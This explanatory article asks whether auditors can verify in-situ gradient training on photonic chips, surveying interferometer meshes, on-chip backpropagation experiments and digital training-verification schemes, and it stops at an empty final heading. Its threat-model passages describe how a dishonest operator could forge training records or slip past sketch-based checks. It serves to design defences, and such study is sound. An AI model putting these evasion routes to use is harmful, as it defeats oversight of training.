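# Can an outside auditor verify training done by in-situ gradient measurement on a photonic chip?

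## What the auditor is asked to confirm

A photonic neural network is a machine-learning system that does part of its arithmetic with light. Laser light enters a chip through several narrow channels called waveguides, mixes inside the chip, and leaves as a pattern of bright and dim outputs that encodes the result of a calculation. Some of these chips can also use light for part of the training, the process that adjusts a network until it performs its task well. The quantities used to adjust the network then exist as light intensities inside the chip, and only the party running the chip observes them.

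The operator is the developer who owns and runs the photonic hardware, and the auditor is the outside party who must decide whether the operator's claims about what it trained are true. A typical claim would be that the network started from certain settings and learned from certain data for a certain number of steps on one particular chip, and that the chip did no other training in the meantime. No published work appears to address how to check such a claim for photonic hardware, so any answer has to be inferred from research on digital training, photonic chips and measurement.

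Researchers have so far shown photonic training only on small tasks. For example, *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a photonic chip that learned a noisy version of exclusive-or, a two-input logic problem, and reached 94% accuracy on its training data after 80 passes through that data. The auditor's question therefore concerns hardware that may be built in the future.

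### One training step

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (a matrix, whose entries are the weights), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Hughes, Minkov and colleagues (2018), in *Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation*, write this as

X_l = f_l(W_l X_{l−1}),

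where X_{l−1} is the vector entering layer l, W_l is the layer's matrix and f_l is its nonlinear function. The function is there because two matrix multiplications in a row amount to a single one, so that without it extra layers would add nothing. In the design that Hughes and colleagues consider, light does the multiplication and electronics does the rest: detectors measure the light, a circuit or computer applies f_l, and a modulated beam carries the result into the next layer. Part of every step is therefore ordinary digital computing.

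A toy example with made-up numbers shows what training does. A layer has two inputs, one output and no nonlinear function. The inputs are 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The target output in the training data is 2. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is half the squared difference between output and target, which here is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5.

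The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. In this example each slope equals the output minus the target, times the input, which gives −1 for one weight and −2 for the other. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and the weight with the larger input has the larger effect. A training step moves each weight a small amount in the direction opposite to its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.45, the output rises to 1.5, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Real training repeats this step over many examples. In a network with several layers, the backpropagation algorithm finds the slopes by carrying the error from the output back toward the input.

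Anyone who has the old weights, the inputs, the target and the step size can redo this calculation and check whether 0.6 and 0.45 are right. With in-situ gradient measurement, the operator records the slopes, −1 and −2, as instrument readings instead of computing them.

### The interferometer and the mesh

The chips in question are built from Mach-Zehnder interferometers (MZIs). *Integrated photonic computing* (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026) describes an MZI as two couplers joined by two parallel waveguides, with a phase shifter on one or both waveguides. The first coupler splits the light into two paths, the phase shifter delays the wave in one path relative to the other, and the second coupler recombines them. The waves add where their crests align and cancel where crest meets trough, so the delay, expressed as an angle θ, determines how much light leaves through each of the two outputs.

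*Unveiling gauge-invariant on-chip phases from light intensity* (Li, Cataldo and colleagues, 2026) gives the power split for an ideal device with light in one input. If the phase difference is θ, a share sin²(θ/2) of the power leaves by the first output and the rest, cos²(θ/2), leaves by the second. At 60 degrees, the outputs carry 25% and 75% of the light. At 180 degrees all the light leaves by the first output, and at zero it all leaves by the second. On the chip that Li and colleagues used at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, the phase shifters are small heaters above the silicon, so the trainable weight is physically a heater current. Taking the phase through a full cycle requires 2.46 milliwatts of heat.

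With light in both inputs the MZI multiplies. Apart from a phase shift common to both outputs, and with the two inputs in step, it applies the matrix

[ sin(θ/2)  cos(θ/2) ]
[ cos(θ/2)  −sin(θ/2) ]

to the two incoming amplitudes, where an amplitude is the height of the wave and its square is the power. Here is a calculated example for 60 degrees. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 go in, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.866 × 0.8 = 0.993 comes out on one side, 0.866 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.120 on the other. Squaring gives 98.6% and 1.4% of the power. If the two beams did not interfere and their powers simply added, the split would be 57% to 43%. Detectors register only power, and settings of θ and −θ give the same powers from a single lit input, so one such reading does not settle which matrix the device is applying.

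A mesh is a network of MZIs in which the outputs of one feed the inputs of its neighbors. Each MZI mixes two channels, and after enough layers light from every input can reach every output. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1994 method by Michael Reck and coworkers, which breaks any unitary matrix (one that preserves total power) into a triangle of two-channel steps. A later layout by William Clements and coworkers halved the number of devices the light crosses in sequence. For matrices that do not preserve power, designers can put a row of attenuators between two meshes. The Stockholm chip uses the Clements layout, with 12 channels and 66 MZIs. Each MZI has two phase shifters, one to set how the light divides and the other to set the relative phase of the two inputs.

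Training such a network means adjusting the phases. In another calculated example, the 60-degree MZI with one lit input should send 50% of the light to the output that now gets 25%. With the same loss as before, the slope of the loss is −0.108 per radian of phase. A step size of 1 moves the phase to 66.2 degrees, which raises the output to 29.8%. The formula gives the slope for one ideal device, while for a mesh, the method of Hughes and colleagues obtains the slopes for all the phase shifters from three passes of light through the chip.

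An operator could instead train a computer model of the chip and copy the finished settings across. Hughes and colleagues object that the result is only as good as the model, and that training on an ordinary computer loses any gain in speed or energy efficiency from the optics. The operator could also nudge each phase shifter in turn and watch the output, which needs no model, but the work grows with the number of phase shifters. These are good reasons to measure gradients in the chip, so an auditor may one day have to deal with such readings.

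### Repeating a step

Replay means repeating a recorded training step and comparing the result with the record. It works well on digital computers because they store numbers as finite strings of bits and round by fixed rules, so the same operations on the same inputs in the same order give the same bits on another machine. Exact replay takes some care because parallel processors may add numbers in varying order, which can change the last digits. But nothing physical prevents it, and an auditor can buy or rent a second computer.

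An optical step has no such guarantee. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026), a review of computing with waves, describes optical networks as "analog physical approximators" and not as exact versions of digital arithmetic. Qin and colleagues list the usual causes of error: phase drift, heat leaking between neighboring components, and small fabrication differences between devices. These errors accumulate as circuits grow.

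Fabrication is the most awkward of these for replay because it ties the record to one chip. If an MZI has a hidden offset of 3 degrees and the operator sets 60, the light undergoes a phase shift of 63 degrees, and the first output carries 27.3% of the power instead of the 25% the formula gives. Another chip from the same production line will have other offsets, so the recorded heater currents would make it apply a different matrix. Training on the chip increases this dependence because the finished settings suit that chip's flaws. Hughes and colleagues consider it a strength that their method assumes no particular model of the mesh and so copes with imperfect couplers, but an auditor with a nominally identical chip cannot expect the settings to work the same way there.

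Random and systematic error need separate treatment. Random error varies from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces it. If the readings are independent, the mean of a hundred has a tenth of the random error of a single reading. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, so the 3-degree offset remains even after a million readings.

Li and colleagues measured how repeatable the Stockholm chip's output is and how well a computer simulation, the chip model, predicts it. They fitted the model to the chip, then ran twenty configurations ten times each, setting every current afresh each time. They scored the disagreement between patterns of output power, with zero meaning that two patterns match. Repeated readings scored 0.000056 on average against the mean of the other repeats, and 0.0045 against the chip model's predictions, which is 81 times as much. For small differences, this score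 grows with the square of the gap between patterns, so the gap itself was roughly nine times larger (a calculation from their figures, not a result they report). They also checked whether stray heat from idle heaters could explain the mismatch and found that it was far too weak. They attributed the remainder to the model.

This suggests that repeating a step on the original chip could be a much more precise test than comparing the record with a simulation, because averaging cannot remove the simulation's own error. The evidence comes from one chip held at 25 °C in a laboratory, so it is unclear how closely a chip would reproduce its earlier results after a year of use. Repeating the step on the original chip also makes the auditor dependent on the operator's hardware.

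### Mistakes, savings and deceit

How much checking is enough depends on what the operator might be doing. The easiest case is an honest operator who makes mistakes, such as using a detector that is out of calibration, loading the wrong version of a data file, or keeping a log with an hour missing. These errors can be large, but nobody has tried to hide them, and the operator will help find them. Replaying a few steps and comparing a few instruments may be enough.

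An operator who cuts costs is harder to catch. Measuring gradients at every step takes time and equipment, while training a computer model and programming the result into the device can produce something similar for less money. Hadia and colleagues describe this as common practice, and it is legitimate when declared. But an operator who had promised in-situ training could do it secretly and fill the record with simulated readings. If the Stockholm figures are typical, those readings would differ from the real chip's by more than repeat measurements differ from each other, and an auditor able to run the chip would have a fair chance of noticing. Because this operator wants to save money, they would have no reason to fake the record if that cost more than doing the training as promised.

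Someone who sets out to deceive has no such limit. They might want to hide forbidden training data or a second training run, and success may be worth far more than the forgery costs. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on digital AI chips, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want developers to be able to make reliable, externally verifiable claims about specific training runs, using mechanisms that withstand skilled and well-funded attackers. Applied to photonics, that standard means assuming that the operator knows the auditor's methods, has a good model of the chip, and can take genuine readings from the right chip while it does the wrong job. Small falsehoods may be the most useful. Over 10,000 steps, independent random errors of one unit each typically add up to about 100 units, while a deliberate push of one unit in the same direction at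 each step adds up to 10,000 if nothing corrects it.

An operator can use a commitment as one way to protect a record against later tampering. A commitment is a short cryptographic value, published in advance, that fixes the record without revealing it. To make one, the operator feeds the record and a secret random number into a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single digit of the file gives an unrelated string, and with a sound hash function there is no practical way to find a second file that gives the same string. The random number keeps outsiders from guessing a likely record and testing the guess. When the operator later hands over the file and the number, the auditor recomputes the string and compares it with the published one. The auditor can therefore detect whether the operator rewrote the record after learning which steps would be replayed,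 but not whether a reading was false when the operator first recorded it.

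## How a mesh measures its own gradients, and who sees the readings

To measure gradients in a mesh, an operator has to send light through it in both directions, set and measure the waves at its edges, and measure the optical power beside every phase shifter. Hughes and colleagues worked out the method in theory and tested it in simulation, and several laboratories have since built chips that train with light. These chips differ considerably in which quantities are digitized, and an auditor can request only those quantities.

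### Three passes of light

A single complex number, the field, describes the light wave at any point in the mesh. Its magnitude is the wave's amplitude and its angle is the wave's phase. A field of 0.6 is a wave with amplitude 0.6 in step with a reference beam, and a field of 0.5i is a wave with amplitude 0.5, a quarter of a cycle out of step. Power is the square of the amplitude, so these waves carry powers of 0.36 and 0.25.

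The forward pass runs a layer from input to result as in ordinary use, but the operator also records the optical power at each phase shifter.

After the last layer, a computer compares the network's answer with the target and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each output. These sensitivities make up the adjoint signal. In the backward pass, the operator encodes this signal as light, sends it into the output side of the mesh, and again records the power at each phase shifter. The computer then multiplies the signal that emerges on the input side by the slope of the preceding nonlinear function to get the adjoint signal for the layer before.

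For the sum pass, the computer reverses the sign of the phase of the field that emerged on the input side, so that a wave a quarter-cycle ahead is now a quarter-cycle behind. The result is a time-reversed copy of the adjoint light, which in a suitable mesh retraces that light's route in the opposite direction. The operator adds this copy to the layer's original input, sends the combination forward through the mesh, and records the power at each phase shifter a third time.

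Three sets of powers are enough to find the gradient, for the following reason. Let x be the forward field at one phase shifter and a the adjoint field at the same place. Raising the phase by a small angle dη changes the forward field by i·x·dη. The adjoint field measures how strongly the loss responds to a change at that spot, so the loss changes by the real part of a·i·x·dη. The slope is therefore −Im(x·a), where Im means the imaginary part. No detector can read this product directly, since detectors register only power. But when two waves overlap, the total power differs from the sum of their separate powers by an interference term, and that term contains the product. Pai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks*, write the result as

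gradient = −Im(x·a) = (p_sum − p_forward − p_adjoint) / 2.

Here p_forward is |x|², p_adjoint is |a|², and p_sum is |x − i·a*|², where a* is the adjoint field with its phase reversed. The factor −i is one more quarter-cycle shift, which the computer builds into the third input. A larger mesh needs more detectors but no more passes.

The method depends on two properties of the mesh. One is reciprocity, which means that light going from input A to output B undergoes the same change in amplitude and phase as light going from B to A. Sending light backwards through the mesh therefore multiplies it by the transpose of the layer's matrix (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped), which is the multiplication that backpropagation requires.

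The other property is low loss, or at least even loss. Hughes and colleagues note that if every route through the mesh absorbs the same share of the light, the operator can correct for it by rescaling the gradients. Uneven loss is worse because the time-reversed wave no longer reproduces the adjoint field. Suppose the waveguide between a phase shifter and the input side absorbs 10% of the power passing through it. The adjoint light passes through it on the way out and the time-reversed copy on the way back in, so the copy arrives with only 90% of the correct amplitude. With a forward field of 0.6 and an adjoint field of 0.5, the true gradient is zero, but by this calculation the formula gives −0.024.

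How much this matters in practice is uncertain. In one simulation by Hughes and colleagues, the mesh lost 41% of the light overall, with a difference of roughly 5 to 10% between inputs, and the method still recovered the gradients well. But that mesh had only three MZIs, and light in a large mesh passes through many more places where losses can differ.

### Strong and weak gradients

If the forward field is 0.6 and the adjoint field is 0.5i, their powers are 0.36 and 0.25. Reversing the phase of 0.5i gives −0.5i, and multiplying by −i gives −0.5. In the sum pass, the two waves nearly cancel, leaving a field of 0.1 and a power of 0.01. The gradient is (0.01 − 0.36 − 0.25)/2 = −0.30. With a step size of 0.1, the operator would raise this phase by 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees.

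Now suppose the network is nearly right and the adjoint field is only 0.01i. The sum field is 0.59 and its power is 0.3481, so the gradient is (0.3481 − 0.36 − 0.0001)/2 = −0.006. The operator is now subtracting two large and almost equal numbers. If each power reading has an independent random error of 1%, the error in the gradient is about 0.0025, or roughly 40% of the gradient itself. With the stronger adjoint field the same 1% errors amounted to less than 1% of the gradient. (These error figures are calculations from the formula, not measurements.)

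Experimenters rescale the adjoint signal to avoid this. Pai and colleagues normalize the forward and adjoint signals to the same total power before sending them in. The computer stores the original sizes and uses them to restore the gradient's scale. In the example, the operator would send in 0.5i instead of 0.01i, measure −0.30 with an error of under 1%, and divide by 50.

An auditor therefore has to treat the scale factor as part of the evidence. It exists only in the computer, and the auditor cannot tell from the power readings alone how large the gradient was. An operator who misstated the scale factor could make one training example count double and another count for almost nothing, even though every optical reading in the record was genuine.

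The gradient also shrinks as the forward and adjoint fields approach the same phase, however bright they are, and rescaling does not help in that case. With a forward field of 0.6 and an adjoint field of size 0.5 that is only 1.1 degrees out of phase, the gradient is again −0.006, and by the same calculation 1% errors in the powers produce an error of about 60% in the gradient. On their chip, Pai and colleagues saw the relative error of the gradient rise near the end of an optimization, when the two fields were more nearly in phase. Phase errors also do the most harm when the fields are nearly in phase. An error of 5 degrees in the time-reversed adjoint barely alters a gradient of −0.30, but where the true gradient is zero it produces a false one of about 0.026.

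Averaging over several training examples can increase the relative error. When the true gradients for a weight differ in sign across examples, they partly cancel, but a shared systematic error does not. Pai and colleagues found that the relative error was generally much higher for a batch of examples than for a single one, and they trained on one example at a time. Readings from late in a training run will therefore often be the least reliable, and a large relative discrepancy there is weaker evidence of cheating than the same discrepancy near the start.

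### Training on the Stanford chip

In April 2023, Pai, Sun and colleagues at Stanford published the journal version of their experiment in *Science* as *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*. They trained a network of three layers, each a 4×4 matrix. They used one chip, with 15 MZIs in a triangular mesh, and reprogrammed it for each layer in turn. Part of the mesh multiplied by the matrix. The rest set the amplitudes and phases of the incoming light or analyzed the outgoing light, and a fiber switch controlled which way the light traveled.

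An optical tap beside each phase shifter diverts 3% of the light to a small grating, which sends it up out of the chip. An infrared camera above the chip photographs the gratings as bright spots, and software adds up the pixel values in each spot to calculate the power. The camera could not see the whole chip at once, so a motorized stage moved it 15 times for every training step. A run of 1,000 steps needed 15,000 moves, and training took up to 31 hours, most of which was spent waiting for the stage to settle. The team imaged a grid of 6 by 19 spots, so three passes through one layer yield 342 brightness values. A four-channel matrix has only 12 phase shifters to train by the standard count, and most of the other readings measure light on its way in or out.

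The tasks were simple. The network had to sort points on a plane into two classes, with a boundary shaped like a circle or a pair of crescent moons. The team used 200 points for training and 50 for testing, and mislabeled a few on purpose. On the circle task, the trained network correctly classified 93% of the training points and 96% of the test points.

The moons task went less well at first, with accuracy of 87% on the training points and 94% on the test points, because of errors in the phase measurements. The team inferred each phase from four power readings at different settings of an MZI, and the errors carried over into the time-reversed adjoint. When they kept the measured amplitudes but used simulated phases, the gradient error fell by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy rose to 95% on the training points and 98% on the test points. The training figures are better evidence of improvement,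 because they reflect 16 more correct points out of 200, compared with two more out of 50 in the test set.

The corrected run is hard to classify because the information that steered it came partly from light and partly from a simulation. An operator's statement that it "trained in situ" would therefore not establish which kind of run had taken place. The reported accuracies also come partly from a computer, because the team trained the phases on the chip but evaluated them in a digital model of it, after checking that the chip and the model classified points in much the same way.

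A computer did much of the work in the training loop. It took the square root of the measured output powers to produce the nonlinear function, and calculated the slope of that function, the loss and the first adjoint signal. It then subtracted the three sets of powers and applied Adam, an update rule that keeps running averages of past gradients. It also converted phases into heater voltages using an earlier calibration. The training labels therefore affect the optics only through calculations on the operator's computer. If the operator used different labels from the declared ones, the chip would accurately measure gradients for the wrong labels.

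The computer also simulated every step during the experiment so that the researchers could compare predicted with measured powers, which agreed closely. This is good laboratory practice, but it meant that the computer held both a real reading and a plausible substitute at each step. A dishonest operator with the same equipment could store the simulated value instead of the measured one with no extra work.

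### An update that leaves no number

Digitizing the gradients takes time and energy, which gives an operator a practical reason to avoid it. A 64-channel mesh has 2,016 MZIs and 4,032 phase shifters. The three-pass method reads each phase shifter three times, so digitizing every reading would take 12,096 conversions per layer for each training example (calculated from the standard layout). In their preprint, Pai and colleagues put the energy use of a fast comparator, one part of an analog-to-digital converter, at up to 40 femtojoules, compared with about 1 femtojoule per bit for the modulators that encode data in the light.

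Hughes and colleagues had already suggested a way to avoid storing the first two sets of powers. If the operator makes one of the two overlapping fields flicker slowly, the interference term flickers with it, and a circuit can pick out that part of the signal directly. Pai and colleagues developed this into an all-analog update. In the preprint, the phase of the adjoint sweeps through a full cycle. In the journal version, it switches back and forth between two settings, so that the waves combine as a sum and then as a difference, and

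gradient = (p_sum − p_difference) / 4.

With fields of 0.6 and 0.5i, the sum has a power of 0.01 and the difference has an amplitude of 1.1 and a power of 1.21, which gives (0.01 − 1.21)/4 = −0.30 as before. In the proposed circuit, a light detector at the phase shifter feeds an amplifier that subtracts one power from the other. A sample-and-hold circuit, which captures and holds a voltage, then adjusts the phase shifter, so the gradient exists only briefly as a voltage and is lost after the adjustment.

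The same may be true of the weights. Pai and colleagues point out in the preprint that the digital side of such a system need never store the mesh's parameters or have access to them. The trained network could then consist entirely of voltages held on the chip. In that case, an honest operator could not give an auditor the gradient at step 500, or the settings before and after it, because those numbers would never have been recorded.

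Some numbers would still pass through the computer, which in the Stanford design prepares the light that enters each layer, including the sum and difference signals. For a 64-channel mesh, these are 64 fields per signal rather than 4,032 gradients. With these inputs, the starting settings and an accurate chip model, an auditor could in principle calculate what each update should have been, although errors in the model would build up from step to step. An operator using the Adam update rule must also store some history of past gradients for every phase shifter, while plain gradient descent needs none.

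The Stanford team used digital subtraction for all its classifier training runs and tested the analog scheme separately, in two parts. To test the optics, they adjusted a single four-channel matrix toward a target, programmed the sum and difference signals one after the other, and subtracted the camera readings on a computer. The chip lacked the circuit that would combine the two signals optically. To test the electronics, they connected a feedback circuit to one phase shifter. A version of that circuit combines several training examples into one update, so even a recorded voltage would not show what each example contributed.

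The analog measurement was more accurate than digital subtraction. Digital subtraction compares light traveling in opposite directions, which the gratings pick up with different efficiency, whereas the analog scheme compares only forward-going light at the same grating. Pai and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in accuracy. The analog scheme is also less affected by the uneven loss described earlier. In that example, the true gradient was zero and digital subtraction gave −0.024, but the analog scheme gives exactly zero because the sum and difference powers are equal. An operator with no wish to hide anything may therefore choose the analog method, which stores no gradients, because it is cheaper and more accurate. *Analog end-to-end adaptive training with locally-updated physical gradients* (Guo, A and colleagues, 2025) has since reported analog training with local updates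 on a photonic chip.

### Two chips that calculate gradients as products

Not every chip that trains with light uses the three passes. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, Nokia Bell Labs, 2025) describes a chip built from attenuators, which absorb more or less light depending on an electric current. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. For each weight, the chip splits light between two attenuators and subtracts one detected power from the other, so weights can range from −1 to 1. A backward path, separate from the forward one, optically multiplies the output error by the weights to find the error at each earlier unit. The gradient for a weight is the error on its output side times the signal on its input side, as in the toy example with two weights.

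The network has two inputs, eight hidden units and one output. It learned exclusive-or, and then learned to separate 200 points on a plane into two classes laid out like a small checkerboard. After 40 passes through 50 of those points, its best accuracy was 92.5%. The chip performs most of the network's arithmetic, but a microcontroller applies the last nonlinear function and calculates the loss.

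Ashtiani and colleagues also compared three ways of training, with five trials of each from different starting weights. Training and running the network on the chip gave about the same accuracy as doing both on a computer. When the network was trained on a computer and the weights were copied to the chip, accuracy varied considerably between trials, probably because supposedly identical devices on the chip behaved differently. The same programmed weight could differ between them by as much as 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1.

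On this chip, an operator who secretly trained a simulation and copied the weights across would often have ended up with a noticeably worse network. But the digital training in this comparison used an ideal model that left out the chip's flaws. A cheat with a model fitted to the individual chip, like the one Li and colleagues made in Stockholm, might do much better, and the comparison does not test that case.

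*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (September 2026) describes a 16 × 16 array in which each of the 256 weights is a separate MZI that works as an adjustable splitter. Unlike the coherent meshes discussed so far, the array adds up optical powers and does not depend on waves staying in phase across a mesh. It represents each value as the difference between the powers of two beams with different wavelengths, so values can be negative.

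For the backward pass in this design, the controller loads the transposed weights into the array and sends the error in through the ordinary inputs, so the design needs neither reciprocity nor time reversal. To measure a gradient, the controller encodes the signal entering a weight as light and programs the error into a splitter, or the other way round, and the detectors measure the product of the two. The controller then adds up these products over all 200 training examples, multiplies the total by a step size of 0.03, subtracts the result from the weight and looks up the voltage for the new value.

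The researchers recorded every gradient once per pass through the data, before the update. The network has 48 weights and 17 bias terms (constants added to a layer's result), so the 80 passes produced 5,200 recorded gradients. An outsider could use these to check each update with simple arithmetic. But each weight gradient is a total over 200 examples, so an outsider could not tell from the recorded totals alone whether the operator had swapped one example for another. The 94% accuracy comes from a single run, with no separate test set.

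### Which readings exist, and for whom

The table lists what each design digitizes. The last column is an inference from the equipment, because the researchers were not designing for an outside audit.

| Design | What becomes a digital number | Where it is stored | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford training runs (Pai and colleagues) | Inputs and outputs of each layer, adjoint signals, scale factors, three powers per phase shifter, gradients | The laboratory computer, at least until the update | Whoever controls the computer; anyone with a second camera above the chip could see the taps |
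| All-analog update, as proposed by the Stanford team | Inputs and outputs of each layer, adjoint signals, scale factors | The control computer; gradients and settings may exist only as voltages on the chip | Nobody sees the gradients unless the designer adds a converter |
| Nokia Bell Labs chip (Ashtiani and colleagues) | Training data, weights, and 45 signals read from the chip through 8-bit converters | The microcontroller's memory | Whoever controls the microcontroller and its software |
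| Lithium niobate core | Detector voltages, corrected products, gradients summed over the data, weights | The data-acquisition modules and their controller | Whoever controls the modules and the controller |

In all four cases, the operator sees the readings. The Nokia design may be the easiest to audit because its inputs, weights and intermediate signals pass through one small memory. A copy of that memory at each step would cover nearly the whole calculation. The copy would be fairly coarse, since an 8-bit converter distinguishes 256 levels and may not register a change of less than about 0.4% of its range.

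An auditor would also need to know at which stage of processing the operator saved each number. On the lithium niobate core, the acquisition modules subtract one detector signal from the other, and the controller applies calibration corrections and adds up partial results. In the Stanford setup, software first converts a camera image into a power value. A file called "readings" could therefore contain the raw voltages or pixels, or the output of a program the operator wrote.

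The Stanford chip is the only one of these where an outsider could easily observe the light directly, because its gratings send light out of the chip. Pai and colleagues expect a commercial version of this laboratory chip to replace the gratings with built-in light detectors, which would remove the slow camera and make training far faster. The light would then stay inside the chip, and an auditor would need an optical tap, included in the design by the manufacturer, to observe it independently.

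## Fixing the claim and the training record in advance

An auditor who cannot observe the light in the chip must rely on the operator's records. These are useful only if the operator states its claim exactly and saves enough about each training step for someone else to check it. Researchers have developed ways to do this for digital training. The photonic record proposed here is inferred from their work, and the sizes given for it are calculated.

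### What the operator might claim

Suppose an operator says that it trained a network for 10,000 steps on a particular dataset, from random starting settings, and that the chip did no other training that month. This statement combines five claims about how much computation took place, which data went in, which procedure the operator followed, whether the finished network came from this run, and whether the chip did any other training.

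The amount of computation is probably the easiest thing to check. For digital chips, O'Gara and colleagues suggest signed measurements of clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The nearest photonic equivalent may be the number of times light passes through a mesh. With 10 layers, 100 examples per step and three passes through each layer per example, 10,000 steps would take 30 million passes. A counter on the modulators that send in the light could confirm that total, but it would not show what the light encoded.

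The auditor needs a hash of every training example, including its label, in the order of use. The hashes do not reveal what the examples contain, so someone still has to examine the examples themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor large training runs on digital chips. It suggests examining the data on a "trusted cluster", an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. The auditor would learn the results of agreed tests but would not see the data.

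The procedure includes the loss function, the step size, the update rule, any random seeds and the starting settings. The starting settings are easy to overlook, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could first train on a private dataset and then present the result as the starting point of the declared run. To prevent this, Shavit would require a known random-number generator to produce the starting weights from a short seed, so that the auditor can regenerate them. On a photonic chip, the seed would determine the programmed phases, and the chip's fabrication errors would add to them.

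Even a perfect record of a training run is useless if the operator then deploys a different network. To link the record to the finished network, the settings at the end of each recorded stretch must match those at the start of the next, and the final settings must match the network's. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), whose *SciCheck* system checks the training of small digital networks, acknowledge that without this test a trainer could submit records from one run and the model from another. In photonics the finished network is a set of phases on one chip, so the record must also identify the chip.

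The hardest claims to verify are that something did not happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the declared uses of computing hardware from checking that there are no undeclared ones. A record of the declared run can help only with the first. For the second, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center lists what its chips did, the verifier checks the list, and they then work out whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation.

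Even within a declared run, it is difficult to prove that certain data were not used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses "forgeability", meaning that someone can replace training examples with others and still get almost identical updates. With analog hardware, it seems unavoidable that the auditor must accept small differences between record and replay, so some of these substitutions may go undetected.

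### Proof-of-learning and training transcripts

One early design, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), uses a hash tree. The developer hashes each piece of the record, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Signing the root fixes the whole record. The developer can later reveal one piece and prove that it belongs to the tree by supplying a few neighboring hashes, ten for a record of 1,024 pieces.

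*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the scheme that most later work builds on. Its main purpose was to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at intervals (checkpoints) and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, loads the weights at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier accepts if the distance between g(θ, x) and θ′ is at most some small ε, where θ is the starting checkpoint, x the data, g the update rule and θ′ the next checkpoint.

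Shavit adapted this to regulation. He calls the full record a training transcript and divides it into the settings needed to repeat the run, the ordered training data and the intermediate checkpoints. The developer reports hashes first and reveals the contents later, on the trusted cluster. Verifying compliance is harder than verifying ownership, because a developer hiding a violation has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the original training.

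*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two later papers that found ways to forge proofs of learning with little computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added statistical tests, such as checking whether a checkpoint fits the data it was supposedly just trained on better than it fits randomly chosen training data. Its protocol then retrains the suspicious segments along with some random ones. In April 2026, Ansari's survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this family of methods as "requires R&D", which it defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

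### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents a working system for language models of up to about 2 billion parameters. A separate program runs alongside the training and records every update.

1. Before the update, the program records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state (the running averages that rules such as Adam keep) and the batch of training data.
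2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from a hash of those entries, the previous record and a secret. If the number is below 0.01, the step must be replayed.
4. For a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared update on the same data and compares the outcome with the fingerprints. It also compares one randomly chosen weight directly.

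Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so changing the record of step 40 would change the hash in step 41, and so on to the end. The program also signs each record with a new key and discards the old one, so no one can later sign an altered version.

The data fingerprint consists of an ordinary secure hash of the batch and a list of hashes of every short run of words or word fragments in it. An auditor can use the list to search the chain for a particular passage and find out whether the model trained on it.

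The weights need a different method, because fingerprinting all of them in full at each step would be slow. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix, call the product a sketch, and hash it. For example, if a row of weights is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the narrow matrix is a single column with entries 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, the sketch is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0. Changing any one weight changes the sketch, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 1.0 has to alter at least two weights by amounts whose effects cancel, such as adding 0.1 to the first and subtracting 0.1 from the last. In general, if a sketch has l numbers per row, a cheat has to alter at least l + 1 weights in a row to keep it unchanged.

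If a false step shows up in the sketch or the optimizer state, the chance of catching it is the chance that the step is replayed, which is 1%. By calculation, one such step has a 99% chance of going undetected, while 300 have about a 5% chance of all going undetected. The proof gives much less protection against alterations that the sketch doesn't register. With 40 sketch numbers per row and 2 billion weights, such an alteration to a single row might change only 41 weights. Calculating from Liu and Sharma's formula, the guaranteed chance of catching it is then about 2 in 10 billion per step. Liu and Sharma rely on experiments for this case. They altered a 100-million-parameter model in ways designed to evade the sketch, and it still detected every altered model they report.

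The overhead is modest. With 1% of steps replayed, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

Liu and Sharma also assume that the hashes and signatures are secure, that the auditor has the starting weights and optimizer state, and that the trainer registers every attempt, with abandoned attempts counted as failures. Without the registration rule, a trainer could start again whenever a replay was about to expose a false step. Their most demanding assumption is that the trainer cannot forge or modify the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. They disguise the program's code, though a determined attacker would probably target it first. They also describe a version that replaces this assumption with cryptographic proof, but they use the disguised program because it is faster.

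### Readings as recorded inputs

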